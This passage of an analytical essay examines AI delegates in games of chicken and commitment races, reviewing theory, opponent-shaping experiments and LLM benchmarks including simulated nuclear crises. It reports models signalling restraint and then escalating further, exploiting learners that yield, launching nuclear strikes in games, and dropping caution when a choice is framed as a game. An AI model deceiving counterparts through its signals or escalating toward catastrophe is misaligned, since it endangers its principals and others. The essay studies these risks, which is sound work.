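| 75% | 0 | −65 | −2.1 |

Occasional refusal is the best of these policies over a wide range of *e*, so a delegate can use it without a precise estimate. Never yielding is best only if fewer than about one opponent in eighteen is bound regardless, and it works less well as more opponents adopt it, because each one adds to *e*. Two delegates that refuse occasionally split the sum when they meet.

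Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, works out the same policy for a chicken game with somewhat different payoffs, where the delegate yields about 97 per cent of the time. He takes the idea from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, where children learn to share sweets. If one child proposes to keep six of ten sweets, the other accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths, so the first child gets, on average, slightly less than the five a fair offer would have brought.

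The calculation assumes that opponents know and believe the policy before they bind themselves. Those that never look it up, or don't believe it, may bind themselves anyway, and they then count towards *e*. They might well disbelieve it, because when the time comes, a delegate that refuses is choosing −90 over 0. A company would have to let its purchasing agent close a production line on a random draw and then explain this to its shareholders.

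The opponent must also lose as much from the disaster as the principal does. If the supplier loses only 10 when its line closes, the delegate has to refuse 25 per cent of the time to make binding unprofitable. Its average payoff drops to 5 − 27.5*e*, and occasional refusal is the best of the three policies only when *e* is between about 7 and 18 per cent. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in. This is poor advice for a buyer that cannot see its supplier's books, because with the payoffs here, a delegate that splits with cooperative opponents and always refuses bound ones earns 5 − 95*e*, which is worse than always yielding once *e* passes 5.3 per cent.

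Finally, the opponent must be unable to take its commitment back. If a supplier could bind itself, be refused and then settle for the split anyway, binding would be worth almost 9.75 to it. One of Samin's readers raised the same problem for the sharing game, where a player can open with a greedy offer and follow it with a fair one if that fails. Samin would reject early offers, explain the policy, and apply it only to an offer that is clearly the last. Another reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and a delegate that refuses to reopen talks will miss those deals.

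### Commitment races

If the side that binds itself first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry, and they may commit to incompatible terms. Schelling illustrated this danger in 1956 with people who bargain by letter and treat a signed oath as absolutely binding. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. He noted that a bargainer whom letters cannot reach has an advantage, as long as the other side knows this, because no message can deter him from signing.

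In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied this to advanced AI. He considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He argues that such agents are bullies, because they make threats whenever threats look profitable, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before it has had time to think carefully about what to commit to. AI systems may also find commitment easier than people do, since they can alter their own code.

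"Early" here refers to whether an agent commits before learning of the other's commitment, not to clock time. An agent is in the weaker position if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, even if it learns by predicting the other agent rather than observing it. Kokotajlo says he is not certain this is a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

In his main example, two AI systems, neither of them greedy, each resolve to punish bullies, defined as those who demand more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war because their standards of fairness differ.

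The two definitions can give different splits. Suppose a buyer and a supplier are dividing 10, and a regulation prevents the supplier from taking more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the buyer 6.67 and the supplier 3.33, because the most the buyer could get is twice the most the supplier could get. If each side commits to the definition that favours it, their demands total 11.67, which is more than the 10 available.

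The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

The delay turns the race back into an ordinary game of chicken. With the usual payoffs, binding is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side binds itself during the delay is below 1/19. Two sides that understood this would rarely cause a disaster. The risk is much greater if each believes it alone is quick enough to commit.

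Conditional commitments can prevent a clash, but deciding whether to make one is itself a game of chicken. Suppose each AI could demand 60 per cent unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI which expects its rival to back down on finding a clash has a reason to make an unconditional demand instead. If both choose conditional commitments, they can settle. If only one does, it gets 40 per cent, and if neither does, they fight.

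*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) explains why conditional commitments work better in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can agree to aim for mutual cooperation, so "I will cooperate if you do" is enough. In chicken, they may disagree about which good outcome to aim for, and a conditional promise doesn't settle that disagreement.

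Attaching conditions to a commitment can even strengthen the side that commits first. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments that depend on other players' commitments. Players can make such commitments using public programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The paper's example uses the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Normally, a letter ordering retaliation deters an attack. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or leave the country defenceless.

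Landis and Schwartzbach also compared two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one, a seller with a self-executing commitment can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so lose a deposit. The other is safe from such attacks. Checking a set of rules for this weakness is computationally hard in general, but efficient when there are only two players and each can see all earlier moves. A company that lets an agent trade through automated contracts should probably have someone check the contracts as well as the agent.

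### Should a delegate ignore threats?

The standard reply to Kokotajlo is that sensible agents would not enter such races, because threatening a sensible agent gains nothing. Its supporters appeal to logical decision theories, under which an agent chooses the policy that would leave it best off, given how others will act if they predict that policy. An agent that best-responds, choosing only the action that is best now, yields to a bound opponent, which is why opponents bind themselves. Samin argues that an agent using the occasional-refusal policy would rarely receive threats.

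Samin applies the policy even to a "stone", a player that stands firm mechanically. A reader objected that anyone would get out of the way of a boulder rolling down the road, so opponents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that an agent should avoid a natural boulder but shouldn't yield to one that somebody rolled because they expected people to yield. Nor should it yield to a messenger with no authority to negotiate, since the refusal is aimed at whoever sent him.

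An agent that ignores threats has to decide what counts as one. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is acting in its own interest and would do so even if its warnings never changed anyone's behaviour, so an agent that ignored the bank would lose the house. The supplier's layoffs may be meant to frighten the delegate, or the line may really be losing money at the old price. The delegate has to judge which it is from outside the company, and a supplier that understands the delegate's policy will make its threats look like ordinary business decisions.

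Another objection is that threateners can reason in the same way as their targets. A target wants to make threats pointless by refusing no matter what the threatener does, but the threatener likewise wants to make refusal pointless by carrying out its threat regardless of the target's response. One of Samin's critics argues that the two face the same decision, so appealing to rationality doesn't show which should adjust to the other.

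The disagreement is partly about who moves first in logical time, meaning whose reasoning the other side takes as given. The delegate's policy can deter the supplier only if the supplier works it out before deciding whether to bind itself. If the supplier binds itself without considering the policy, the delegate's refusal causes a disaster without deterring it. The critic allows that something such as cooperation among the many possible targets of threats may break the tie in their favour, but thinks that other factors could favour the threateners.

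The reply is more convincing in everyday commerce, where suppliers can test an agent or ask other suppliers how it behaves. They would learn that the agent sometimes refuses, and those that paid attention would stop binding themselves. The reply is weaker for first encounters between powerful agents that have already committed themselves, the case that worries Kokotajlo.

Occasional refusal also limits the damage when the two sides sincerely disagree about fairness. In the regulated supplier example, the buyer thinks the supplier's fair share is 3.33, but the supplier demands 5. If disaster again costs each side 90, the buyer can make the extra demand unprofitable by refusing about 1.8 per cent of the time. That is much better than certain disaster, though over 40 such disputes the chance of at least one disaster would exceed one-half.

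*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes another way to reduce the damage when commitments conflict. Each side decides what to demand without looking at the other's commitment, and attaches penalties that grow with the overlap between demands instead of threatening total destruction. If both demand 51 per cent of a pie, the proposed penalties leave each with 47 per cent. The post argues that agents have plenty of time to think, as long as they don't look at each other first.

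Within days the author found a possibly fatal flaw. A delegate could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. Those opponents were not responding to the policy, so yielding to them should not encourage others to bind themselves. But with this exception in place, an opponent can again win by binding itself before it learns of the exception, or by convincingly pretending that it did.

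With the chicken payoffs, a delegate that could perfectly identify opponents who are bound regardless would earn 5 − 5*e* instead of 5 − 9.5*e*, where *e* is the share of such opponents. If *e* is a tenth, the delegate would gain 0.45 per contest. But if strategic opponents learned to pass for ignorant ones, the delegate would yield to everyone, and the principal would lose the 4.05 per contest it gets from occasional refusal.

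## Simple games: learning programs and language models playing chicken

Somebody has to write the rule of occasional refusal into the delegate. Many programs instead work out how to play from the payoffs they receive, and an opponent that understands their learning method can influence what they learn.

### How stubborn play teaches a learner to yield

In the simplest form of Q-learning, a standard learning method, a program keeps an estimate of what each move is worth. After each round, it shifts the estimate for the move it just played part of the way towards the payoff it received. It then usually picks the move with the higher estimate.

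Suppose the aircraft maker's agent learns this way over many games of chicken with the usual payoffs, moving its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new payoff. Its past opponents have yielded, so it values standing firm at 10 and yielding at 5. It then meets a supplier that always stands firm.

| Round | Learner's move | Its payoff | Estimate for yielding | Estimate for standing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
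| Start | | | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Stands firm | −90 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Yields | 0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | Yields | 0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 11 | Stands firm, as an experiment | −90 | 1.9 | −9.0 |

One disaster is enough to teach the learner to yield. Its estimate for yielding then falls towards 0 but never below it, so it keeps yielding, and its one experiment with standing firm lowers the estimate for that move further. The first round costs the supplier 95 compared with a split, but the supplier gains 5 in every later round in which the learner yields, so it recovers the cost in 19 rounds. A learner that shifted its estimates by only a hundredth each time would return to standing firm several times, and would yield for good only after eleven disasters spread over about 250 rounds. By then the disasters would have cost its principal 990, while the supplier would be slightly better off than if the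 two had split every time.

No firm goes through eleven ruinous closures, so an agent would learn this way in simulation or over many small purchases, then bring the habit to the big contract.

Experimenting gives the learner some protection. If it stands firm at random in more than 5 per cent of rounds, this works like occasional refusal, and the supplier would do better to split. But designers usually have a program experiment less as it learns, which removes the protection.

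In 2001 the computer scientists Michael Littman and Peter Stone described a strategy they called Bully. A program using it works out a learning opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, picks the move that would then give it the highest score, and keeps playing that move. In chicken, the program stands firm, the learner yields, and the program gets 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, both stand firm, so the program gets only 1.

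Better learning methods do not solve the problem. In the long run, a no-regret learner does about as well as it would have done by repeating any single move against the same opposing moves. In 2019 Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved that, under mild assumptions, a strategic player can get at least as much from such a learner as it would by committing first, which in chicken is 10 a round. The no-regret guarantee doesn't help the learner because it takes the opponent's moves as given. Against a supplier that always stood firm, always yielding was the best policy, so a learner that yielded has no regret. The regret calculation leaves out the splits that the supplier would have accepted from a buyer that yielded less readily.

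An opponent that knows the learning rule can also plan around it. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024, *Strategizing against Q-learners*) treat a Q-learner's estimates as the state of a system that the other player steers with its own moves, and quantify how much a sophisticated player can gain this way. The supplier in the table could work out before the first round that one disaster would be enough.

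A delegate can also teach its partner by using a "leader" strategy, an idea that *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) credits to Littman and Stone. A leader cooperates towards a target outcome as long as its partner does, and otherwise retaliates until the deviation is no longer profitable. Suppose the target is an even split and the partner stands firm once, taking 10 instead of 5. If the delegate then stands firm for two rounds and the partner yields, the partner has made 10 in three rounds instead of 15, while the delegate has made 20. However, a delegate that retaliates against a Bully loses 90 a round.

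### Steering how another agent learns

A naive learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that when two naive learners play chicken, one learns always to stand firm and the other always to yield. A learner that takes account of its opponent's learning can determine which of them yields. In the paper's examples, one such learner mostly stands firm and gets its opponent to yield almost every time. It does so by moving towards standing firm unconditionally, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

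Modelling the opponent helps an agent, but it can also make the agent easier to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018), a learner that models an opponent who is also modelling it outperforms that opponent at chicken. The agent in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds the best response to fixed, naive and reasoning opponents in matching pennies, a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This is desirable in matching pennies, but an agent that finds the best response to every opponent in chicken will yield to all the stubborn ones.

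Opponent shaping is the deliberate steering of another agent's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested it with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The copies played 20-round games of chicken and were trained on their payoffs. In the baseline, both were naive learners that updated after every game. In the main experiment, one copy was a shaper. It saw running counts of past outcomes and updated only after a series of five games, while its opponent kept updating after each game. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that raised its later payoffs by changing what the opponent did.

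| Pairing | First player's average payoff per round | Opponent's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shaper against a naive learner | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Shaper against a learner that at first yields about 75% of the time | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper against a learner that at first yields about 25% of the time | 2.95 | 1.05 |

In every run between naive learners, one ended up standing firm and the other yielding, for payoffs of roughly 3 and 1. Each player got the higher payoff about half the time, which is why their average payoffs in the first row are equal. The shaper consistently got the higher payoff, which halved its opponent's average. Starting with a more stubborn learner made almost no difference. A naive learner that received a summary similar to the shaper's gained no comparable advantage, so the extra information does not explain the result.

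In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its cooperation, ending with a payoff of 3.96 a round to the opponent's 0.10. In chicken, it just began yielding much less often early in training. A Bully would do much the same, so an opponent probably doesn't need a special training method to exploit a learner in chicken.

The experiment used one small model that could only name a move, with no reasoning or conversation. It also depended on the victim's weights changing between games. A company is exposed to this if it retrains its agent on past deals, because its suppliers help produce the training data, but not if its agent's weights are fixed.

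### How language models play a single round

Most companies will start with a general-purpose model that nobody has trained on their suppliers. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such models on 1,535 short, high-stakes stories, each built around one of six simple games. They used a language model to write the stories from a catalogue of AI risks and filtered out any that did not fit the intended game. Overall, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time.

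Chicken accounts for 379 of the stories. A model read each one from both sides and recommended a move for each, without learning anything about the other player, so its opponent was a copy of itself. On average both sides yielded in 77 per cent of the stories, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Both yield | One yields | Neither yields, or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 97% | 3% | 0% |
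| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 27% | 31% | 42% |

A model with a high score in the first column does well against a copy of itself, but a Bully can exploit it. GPT-5.2 yielded about 98.5 per cent of the time. With the aircraft payoffs, an opponent that always stood firm against such a model would average 8.5 a round, compared with 4.9 if it always yielded. Against the average model, which yielded about 83 per cent of the time, the same opponent would lose about 7 a round, because a disaster scores −90. But the benchmark's payoffs never go below −10. If a disaster scored −10, standing firm would score higher than yielding against any model that yielded more than two-thirds of the time, including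 the average one.

These calculations assume that the models would play the same way against a stubborn opponent, which Cobben and colleagues did not test. Their results for pairs of different models combine answers that each model had already given. The models were not reacting to each other, so these results cannot show whether an opponent could exploit a model by changing tactics.

The models were fairly predictable. When the researchers ran 13 of them five times on each story in a sample from all six games, 92 per cent of the results matched the most common one for that model and story. An opponent that rehearsed a particular dispute against a copy of the delegate would therefore have a good idea of what the delegate would do.

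General niceness does not fully explain the language models' caution in chicken. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only a table of payoffs, Claude Opus 4.5's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98 per cent to zero, while its score in chicken rose slightly. Across the 14 models tested both ways, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by an average of 47 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and rose by 2 in chicken. Most of these models seem to distinguish between the prisoner's dilemma, where standing firm is safe, and chicken, where it is dangerous.

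Adding the payoffs while keeping the story made outcomes with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less common and equilibrium outcomes 7.7 points more common across the two games combined. The change was largest in the GPT-5 family and a few other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. Equilibrium means that both sides stand firm in the prisoner's dilemma but that one side yields in chicken, so the pooled figure can't show how much harder the models became to pressure into yielding.

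In a sample of four models, Cobben and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning included arguments about preventing a catastrophe more often in chicken than in any other game. This suggests that a supplier might put pressure on a delegate that reasons this way by making the catastrophe look closer.

### Repeated games and fixed opponents

A single round cannot show how a model responds to an opponent that keeps standing firm. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It covers 25 models and 38 games, most lasting ten rounds, and the models see the full history of play. Two of the games are versions of chicken, one of which has a larger penalty for crashing.

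Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against copies of themselves, each other and fixed strategies. The other nine, which were more advanced, played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination. Chicken had four fixed strategies. This design could reveal exploitation, because a researcher could compare a model's earnings against a stubborn program with its earnings against a flexible one.

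Affonso does not publish that comparison. The main result for this group of games is that 20 of the 25 models had a risk-taking index below 0.09. The supplementary notes define the risk-taking rate as the share of rounds in which a model takes the risky option in chicken. If the index is the same measure, those models yielded in more than 91 per cent of rounds. An average over all opponents doesn't show whether they yielded to everybody or learned to stand firm against players that backed down, but the public data could be used to check this.

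The models differed much more in how often they cooperated. In a group of ten games that includes four prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, at 71.5 per cent, while GPT-5 Nano did so only 1.5 per cent of the time. An aircraft maker therefore could not use an agent's cooperation score to predict how it would behave when a supplier threatened to close the line.

One of the bargaining games is closer to a clash of commitments. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 on average, so two copies of the same model would typically leave some tokens unclaimed. An opponent that knew a model would ask for 35 could safely ask for 65.

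One model, Llama 3.3 70B, even rewarded aggression. In the cooperation games, it cooperated 22 per cent of the time after its opponent had not cooperated, and 14 per cent after its opponent had. An opponent that noticed this would have a reason to be hostile. But both rates are low, and neither comes from a game of chicken.

An opponent who has studied one model may not be able to apply those lessons to its successor. OpenAI's small models went from cooperating half the time (GPT-4o Mini) to hardly ever (GPT-5 Nano), while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four versions. If a company upgrades its purchasing agent, a supplier's rehearsals against the old one may become useless, but the company's own tests will also be out of date.

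### A war game with different payoffs

Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games that look like brinkmanship in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and each model played only against copies of itself. Kenneth Payne's tournament of simulated crises instead has different models play each other.

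The prompt ranks the outcomes instead of giving numbers. The best is to attack a player that does nothing, followed by peace, then by both sides attacking, and the worst is to do nothing and be attacked. That is the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma, not of chicken. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Games ending in war | One attacker | Two or more attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
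| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 25 games | 27 games |
| Three players | 81% | 14 games | 51 games |
| Two players told that there are ten periods | 100% | 28 games | 52 games |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 27 games | 7 games |

These figures don't necessarily show that language models are reckless. GPT-5 gave a cautious reason for attacking in the first period, arguing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In chicken, the worst outcome is for both sides to attack, so the same reasoning would lead it to yield.

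The 100 per cent war rate is also specific to this kind of game. In a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will end after ten periods, attacking is the best move in the tenth period whatever happened before. Restraint in the ninth therefore can't secure restraint in the tenth, so attacking is best in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models' outputs included this argument. It doesn't apply to chicken in the same way, because chicken's last round has more than one equilibrium.

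The war rate was lower when the models could send messages, but what they said to each other can't be the main reason. Each message went into a public log that players could read only from the next period onwards, and 33 of the 34 wars in that condition began in the first period, before anyone could have read a message. The drop must therefore come mainly from the models knowing that they would be able to communicate, or from some other effect of the changed prompt.

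The fall was also entirely in joint attacks, which dropped from 27 games to 7. One side attacked a peaceful opponent in 25 games without messages and 27 with them. Messages therefore did not reduce one-sided attacks, which are what matter to a principal worried about exploitation.

Because each model played only against copies of itself, the study cannot show which models others could exploit, but the results strongly suggest that Claude Sonnet is one. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player game, while 95 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war. Had Chupilkin paired the two, Sonnet would probably have suffered many surprise attacks. In this game, it would have done better to attack as well.

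### Models that hear about a commitment

Cobben and colleagues tested commitments, but only commitments to yield. They gave six models the same stories with an extra passage. In one version, the other party had signed a binding legal agreement to take the cooperative action, with large penalties for breaking it. In another, the other party had only sent a message saying that it intended to take that action.

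In chicken, the share of stories in which neither side yielded rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with the message and 38 per cent with the contract. The researchers had told each side that the other would yield. Standing firm is the best reply to a player that is bound to yield, but when both sides stood firm, they crashed. As theory predicts, the binding contract had a larger effect than the message, which only stated an intention.

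So the models do not always yield in chicken, and information about the other side's commitments can change their choices. They would probably also respond to an opponent that had bound itself to stand firm, by yielding. Yielding is the best reply to such an opponent and is consistent with the caution that the models usually show in this game, whereas they have to overcome that caution to stand firm against a player that is bound to yield.

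But this is a prediction, because no language model in these experiments was told that its opponent had already bound itself to stand firm, which is the case that matters most for a delegate in brinkmanship. The closest is Affonso's use of fixed strategies, where a model has to infer from the history of play that its opponent will not back down.

A researcher could run the test with few resources by changing the contract passage so that the other party has bound itself to stand firm, then showing the changed version to one side only. They would need a fair number of runs to distinguish a model that always yields from one that occasionally refuses, because a model that refuses 5 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of yielding in all of 60 trials.

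To measure exploitability as well, the researcher would have to let the opponent study the model's record before deciding whether to commit, then compare the principal's payoff with its payoff against an opponent that cannot commit.

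## Simulated crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models lead opposing states through simulated nuclear crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model could compare its opponent's threats with a record of that opponent's moves, whereas ten rounds of chicken provide the record but no threats.

### How the tournament worked

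Each game put two models in charge of rival nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had a bigger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two models moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal was a public statement of what it intended to do, and the action did not have to match it. A memory panel showed each model its opponent's last five signals and actions, and displayed the worst mismatches between them for longer.

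The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number, which the models never saw. These are some of the rungs:

| Rung | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Symbolic concession |
| 0 | All forces return to their starting positions |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
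| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and more of it when the gap was wider. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. Any action at 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three rungs. The simulation told the model about its own accident but showed its opponent only the result.

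Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the models were told this.

### Restraint with and without a deadline

These are the results of the 18 games between different models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 won, 0 lost | 2 won, 4 lost | 8 won, 4 lost |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 won, 4 lost | 6 won, 2 lost | 6 won, 6 lost |
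| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 won, 3 lost | 3 won, 5 lost | 4 won, 8 lost |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action was 78 on the ladder, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. Its opponents came to expect restraint and kept escalating. In one game, Claude had already used a tactical nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 had gone no further than nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 warned of "appropriate measures", Claude called this the moment "to break their resolve". In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it responded with more restraint.

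With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action rose to 200. In a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, it was behind Claude on the last turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude had forecast another conventional assault because GPT-5.2 had done what it signalled for five turns in a row. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and interpreted an earlier, unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout.

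Gemini made the same mistake in a scenario about regime survival. After 18 turns of mostly restrained play, it forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

In each case the opponent had correctly inferred a pattern from the earlier turns, but the pattern stopped holding as the deadline approached. A supplier could misjudge the aircraft maker's agent in the same way. If the agent has given way for weeks on delivery dates and payment terms, the supplier may expect it to give way on price too, and discover on the last day that the agent would rather let the line close. Early softness then harms the principal twice, first through the concessions themselves and then by encouraging the supplier to push too far.

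Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. On this view, the training makes the model reluctant to escalate, but enough pressure can overcome the reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2's critical risk rose as it stood to lose more by yielding. While turns remained, GPT-5.2 lost only a little territory by holding back, and it might regain that later. On the last turn, holding back meant losing the game. In the aircraft case, the delegate's critical risk would rise from 10 to 90 per cent if the principal lost 80 by signing instead of 0. So a delegate that yielded easily can start refusing to yield while its goals stay the same.

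### Three ways of handling credibility

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other on the ladder. Opponents also rated each model's credibility every turn.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Opponents rated its signals highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
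| Gemini | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, and its actions below 200 matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. It went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent of the time above 500. On turn 40 of one game it signalled that it would move tactical weapons forward, but instead threatened to destroy cities. Its opponents never adjusted, although the pattern was visible in their memory panels. GPT-5.2 attributed this pattern to "poor self-calibration".

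Payne considers this a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The evidence that it was deliberate is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. In the passage he quotes as Claude's acknowledgment of the strategy, Claude explains why it went further than it expected its *opponent* to go, and doesn't mention its own signal. The pattern would harm an opponent equally whether or not Claude intended it.

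Gemini came closest to feigning recklessness. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote. But it won only a third of its games, which does little to support the idea that seeming reckless makes opponents give way.

Payne briefed the models to expect recklessness from one side. He told whichever model led State Beta that its leader was unpredictable, cunning and decided things by intuition "with bravado". He told State Alpha's leader that Beta's tolerance for risk was "dangerously high". Gemini's remarks about its own style and GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as erratic both repeat the briefing almost word for word. According to his footnote, one passage Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach comes from Claude playing State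 Beta. All three models played both sides, so the briefing probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Separate figures for each model in each role would show how much it explains.

GPT-5.2 matched its actions to its signals most often, but many of those signals were of restraint. It often failed to carry out its threats. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", of which GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's, so Claude's fiercer reputation did almost nothing to make its threats work. Claude probably won its open-ended games by escalating further than its opponents, which the rules rewarded whether or not anybody backed down.

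### Threats that rarely made anyone back down

Payne found that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at 125 or above that had a following turn. For actions at 450 or above, his text gives 18 per cent, but his table lists 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. GPT-5.2 accounts for two of the four. Payne suggests that its escalation worked better because it came as a surprise, but two cases are too few to show this.

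He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Compliance was rare, at 25 per cent of cases, but the other 75 per cent include opponents that carried on at the same level as well as those that escalated. There is also no figure for how often a model lowered its action when nobody had made a nuclear threat. If that rate was below 25 per cent, the threats helped, and if it was higher, they backfired.

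Threats had little chance of working on the turn when a model made them because, according to Payne's appendix, the opponent saw each signal only on the following turn, next to the action that had confirmed or contradicted it. Models could make threats about later turns but could not bind themselves to carry them out. The tournament therefore tested reputation and escalation, but not precommitment.

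In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options below zero, which were concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 45 choices (6.9 per cent). Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

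Conceding would also have been a poor move, because it would have lost territory against almost any reply and the rules offered no settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting on. The scenarios discouraged it too. In one, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down.

The payoffs differed from those of chicken because mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose 1000, an all-out nuclear attack, on the same turn. A model that launched such an attack alone gained territory. This happened three times in the tournament. Gemini chose one of the attacks. The other two were accidents in which the simulation raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 to 1000. GPT-5.2 won both games as a result, whereas in brinkmanship such an accident is the disaster that both sides fear.

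On any one turn, the worst result was to hold back while the opponent escalated. That makes the game closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and Payne compares it to a repeated one. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided who won. The models took this into account, and Claude, when leading by 3.98 points, wrote that it was "close to total victory".

GPT-5.2's defeats therefore don't show that a restrained delegate would lose at brinkmanship. Yielding can avert a disaster in chicken, but GPT-5.2 avoided very little harm by yielding in this game. But its reasoning suggests it played as if the danger were real. It called nuclear use "extremely dangerous" before its last-turn strike against Claude, and went ahead because the alternative was certain defeat.

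*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses even more lopsided rules. Two states compete for a resource, but only one has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game immediately. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Calling something a game evidently makes models less cautious, which is another reason not to assume that a purchasing agent would act like a simulated head of state.

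### How much 21 games can show

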